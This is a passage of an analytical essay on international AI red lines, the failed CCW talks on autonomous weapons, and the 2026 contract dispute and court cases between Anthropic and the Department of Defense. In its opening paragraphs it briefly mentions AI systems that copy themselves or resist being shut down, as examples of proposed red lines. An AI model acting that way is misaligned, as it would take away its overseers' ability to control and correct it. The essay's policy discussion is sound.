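In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and AI researchers, signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do and what people must never use it for. The journalist Maria Ressa announced the call at the UN General Assembly.

The organisers' examples of possible red lines included autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, as well as AI systems that copy themselves or resist being shut down. The weapons example borrowed the idea of "meaningful human control" from the CCW debate. But the organisers pointed to older treaties, such as those on nuclear and biological weapons, as evidence that rivals can agree on limits. The CCW talks had not yet produced anything they could present as a success.

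Some of the same people took part in both efforts. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, whose research centre at Berkeley helped organise the call, had addressed the CCW's informal talks on autonomous weapons in 2015. Like the founders of the Future of Life Institute, Russell was already worried about advanced AI by then, so he did not come to the subject through the weapons dispute.

The call also had the same weakness as the weapons talks. A red line needs a definition, a way to detect violations and states willing to accept it, and the signatories left most of that work to governments. By early December 2026, governments did not appear close to an agreement on red lines.

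### A dispute over a contract

The issue returned in the United States as a disagreement between Anthropic, a frontier developer, and the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Anthropic supplied the department with its model Claude. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarizes a later court opinion, reports that Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans".

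In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to include "any lawful use" language in its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept that language. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth determined that using Claude in the department's systems posed a significant supply chain risk, and on 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

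The words "any lawful use" mattered in large part because the Geneva talks failed. If the United States had joined a protocol banning some autonomous weapons, using them would have been unlawful, and Anthropic would have had less need for its own prohibition. Without a treaty, the main limits on American use of these weapons were the general law of war and the Pentagon's directive on human judgement, which the department can rewrite.

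The department also had a serious argument. An elected government is normally responsible for deciding how its armed forces fight, and a supplier that can veto lawful missions gains influence that voters never gave it. Anthropic's defenders could answer that a company may choose what it sells, and that the department could buy from someone else. Within days, OpenAI announced an agreement with the department that it said included limits on domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. One company's refusal therefore could not keep frontier models out of military work, although it did make the subject public.

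Two courts have reached different results on different legal questions:

- On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled for Anthropic. Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reports that Lin found unlawful retaliation and no meaningful threat to national security. Popular AI (2026), in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, explains that Lin permanently blocked the wider measures, such as telling contractors to cut unrelated business with Anthropic, but left the department free to choose another supplier.
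- On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2 to 1 for the department in a separate case. The majority held that a 2018 law on the security of federal supply chains allowed it to exclude Claude from its systems, and that it had "ample support" for finding a risk. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) called the decision a victory for President Trump and the Pentagon.

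On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the second case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that the department did not provide the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. The court had not announced a decision when that account appeared the next day.

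Neither ruling decides whether the armed forces may let a frontier model select and attack targets. The cases concern free speech, fair procedure and the government's power over its suppliers, so they will mostly set precedents on those subjects. They could still affect AI governance a good deal, because a developer that expects the government to exclude it for setting limits has less reason to set them.

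This dispute did bring some campaigners from earlier controversies to a frontier developer's side. EFF, which had spent years opposing police face recognition, published *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (Guariglia, 2026) about the California ruling. EFF can care about surveillance and free speech without holding any particular view about advanced AI, so this is another alliance whose members can have different reasons for taking the same side.

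It is harder to say whether Anthropic took its two prohibitions from the older disputes. They closely match the subjects of those disputes, but the company could have reached them through its own work on what models can do safely. In February, Amodei publicly argued largely that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and he allowed that such weapons might one day be necessary for defence. His argument is therefore open to Rosert and Sauer's criticism of objections based on technical failings, and frontier models are improving much faster than the CCW's members negotiate.

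### Were these weapons the easiest win?

Aguirre predicted in 2020 that autonomous weapons would be the easiest AI issue for military powers to reach a successful agreement on. Six years later, they had not agreed to negotiate a binding treaty on them. The Council of Europe, by contrast, had completed a binding convention on civilian AI after about two years of negotiation. Bogosian had correctly said that civilian agreements would be easier. Aguirre's reply still has some force, because the convention excludes national defence and so gives armed forces no practice in accepting limits.

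A fairer comparison is with other agreements on military AI. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement was neither binding nor verifiable, but the two governments agreed on it without a decade of talks, on a subject with much higher stakes. Agreement was probably easier because neither government wanted to hand that decision to a machine, whereas armies expect autonomous drones to win battles.

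Aguirre had also thought that no strong interest groups supported autonomous weapons, but that became less true while the talks continued. The war in Ukraine made drones central to fighting, and in October 2026 the Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command. Such a command will have a budget, and officers and suppliers with reasons to defend it. Pierson expects arrangements to become harder to reverse in this way. Campaigners had started early enough to hope for a ban before that happened, as with blinding lasers, but delays under the consensus rule took up much of the time they had gained.

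The result could mean that this was the wrong place to start, or that any agreement limiting useful military AI is very hard to reach. The second explanation would be worse for governing advanced AI, which armed forces are likely to value even more. The talks do not show which explanation is correct, because military usefulness and the CCW's veto both worked against a treaty from the beginning.

Supporters may now try to separate them by moving to the General Assembly or, as with landmines, to a conference of willing states. Negotiators on advanced AI could not rely on willing states alone, because companies in only a few countries build frontier models, and a treaty without the United States and China would not cover most of those companies.
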